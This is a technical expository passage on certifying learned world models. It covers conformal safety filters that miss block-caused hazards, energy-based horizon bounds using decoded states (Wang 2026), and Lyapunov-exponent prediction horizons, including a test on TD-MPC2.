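All three filters accepted about 2% of the hazards overall, as intended. But the filter with the first encoder accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. The conformal bound applies to the average over all hazards, so it can hold even when the filter accepts a much larger share of one kind.

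The block was visible in the images, but the first encoder had discarded it. Mootz and colleagues showed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The first filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. With the separate encoder, the filter was correct on both scenes in 86% of pairs.

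Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The filter with the separate encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. The other two filters had even fewer wall collisions, largely because they stopped the ball so often. These results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration used random actions, so the 2% bound does not strictly apply to the actions a planner proposes.

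### Which quantity does a latent certificate describe?

The function v in the counterexample decreases as required but describes the wrong thing. Conservation laws raise the same problem. A frictionless pendulum conserves energy, and an engineer can build a latent model that conserves some internal quantity, but that quantity need not be the energy.

Hongbo Wang (2026), in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, therefore decodes the latent state into a position and momentum and puts these into the known energy formula H. Let e₀ be the initial error in H, e_r the error from reading out the physical values, and δ the largest change in the decoded energy per step. The prediction then stays within a distance ε of the correct energy surface for at least

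(m·ε − e₀ − e_r)/δ

steps, rounded down, where m is the smallest slope of H in the region. With m = ε = 1, e₀ = e_r = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, that is four steps.

A common way to make a model conserve energy is to give it a symplectic structure, a geometric property of frictionless mechanics. For a planet's orbit described by its true position and momentum, this reduced the drift per step from 0.45 to 0.07. The advantage disappeared when the variables were learned by a network. The symplectic model's internal energy then stayed nearly constant, but it no longer matched the orbit's physical energy and angular momentum.

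Models trained to keep a learned quantity constant had certified horizons about 1.3 times as long as an unconstrained model's for a pendulum and 2.3 times as long for an oscillator with two resting points. With images as input, such a model reached a horizon of at least one step in nine of ten training runs, compared with four of ten for the unconstrained model. For this result, Wang excluded up to 2.3% of the calibration points, where the decoder was unstable.

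These horizons are only a few steps long, and Wang estimates δ from the largest drift in calibration data, which can miss the worst case. The bound also covers only the prediction's energy, so a predicted pendulum could be half a swing out of step with the real one and still have the right energy. For a safe set, the equivalent remedy would be to evaluate v at the decoded physical state, but an engineer would then still have to name the state variables.

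### Lyapunov exponents and prediction horizons

Some certificates for world models use Lyapunov exponents, which share little with Lyapunov functions beyond the name. A Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate at which a tiny difference between two trajectories grows. After T steps, the difference has changed by a factor of roughly e^(λT). If λ is positive, a prediction with initial error e₀ stays within a tolerance ε for about

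T = ln(ε/e₀)/λ

steps. With λ = 0.1, e₀ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, that is 46 steps. Measuring the start ten times as accurately adds only 23 more.

A system can be unpredictable and still never leave a set. The map x′ = 4x(1 − x) keeps every state between 0 and 1 in that range, but its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2 for almost every starting state, so errors double at each step on average. An initial error of one in a million makes the prediction useless after about 20 steps. The latent map z′ = 0.5z in the counterexample above has a negative exponent, so errors in predicting z shrink, but the machine itself can still diverge.

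*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) proves an exact result for models that respect a symmetry, such as those whose predictions rotate with the scene. If the real dynamics have the same symmetry, such a model's error is the same in the rotated scene as in the original, though it can be large in both. Where the symmetry is only approximate, the difference between the two errors grows according to the exponents.

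A controller can use good estimates of the exponents to decide when to take a new measurement. On a 40-variable model of chaotic weather, a network with the right symmetry recovered the exponents well, while an unconstrained one overestimated the largest by a factor of about three. Wang then used each network's exponents to time new measurements, with the same forecaster and a fixed measurement budget. The inflated exponents triggered measurements too early, which used up the budget. The forecast was outside its tolerance 63% of the time, compared with 10% with the accurate exponents (medians over 20 runs).

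TD-MPC2, a publicly released family of world models for control tasks, has no such symmetry, so the exact theorem does not apply. Wang derives a candidate horizon from the slopes of the latent model and checks it against how fast predictions diverge on held-out data. The candidates were well calibrated where the latent loop magnifies small differences. Where the loop shrinks them, the formula would give an unlimited horizon, so the method does not return one. Larger TD-MPC2 models did not have consistently better calibrated horizons, though Wang tested only one trained model of each size.
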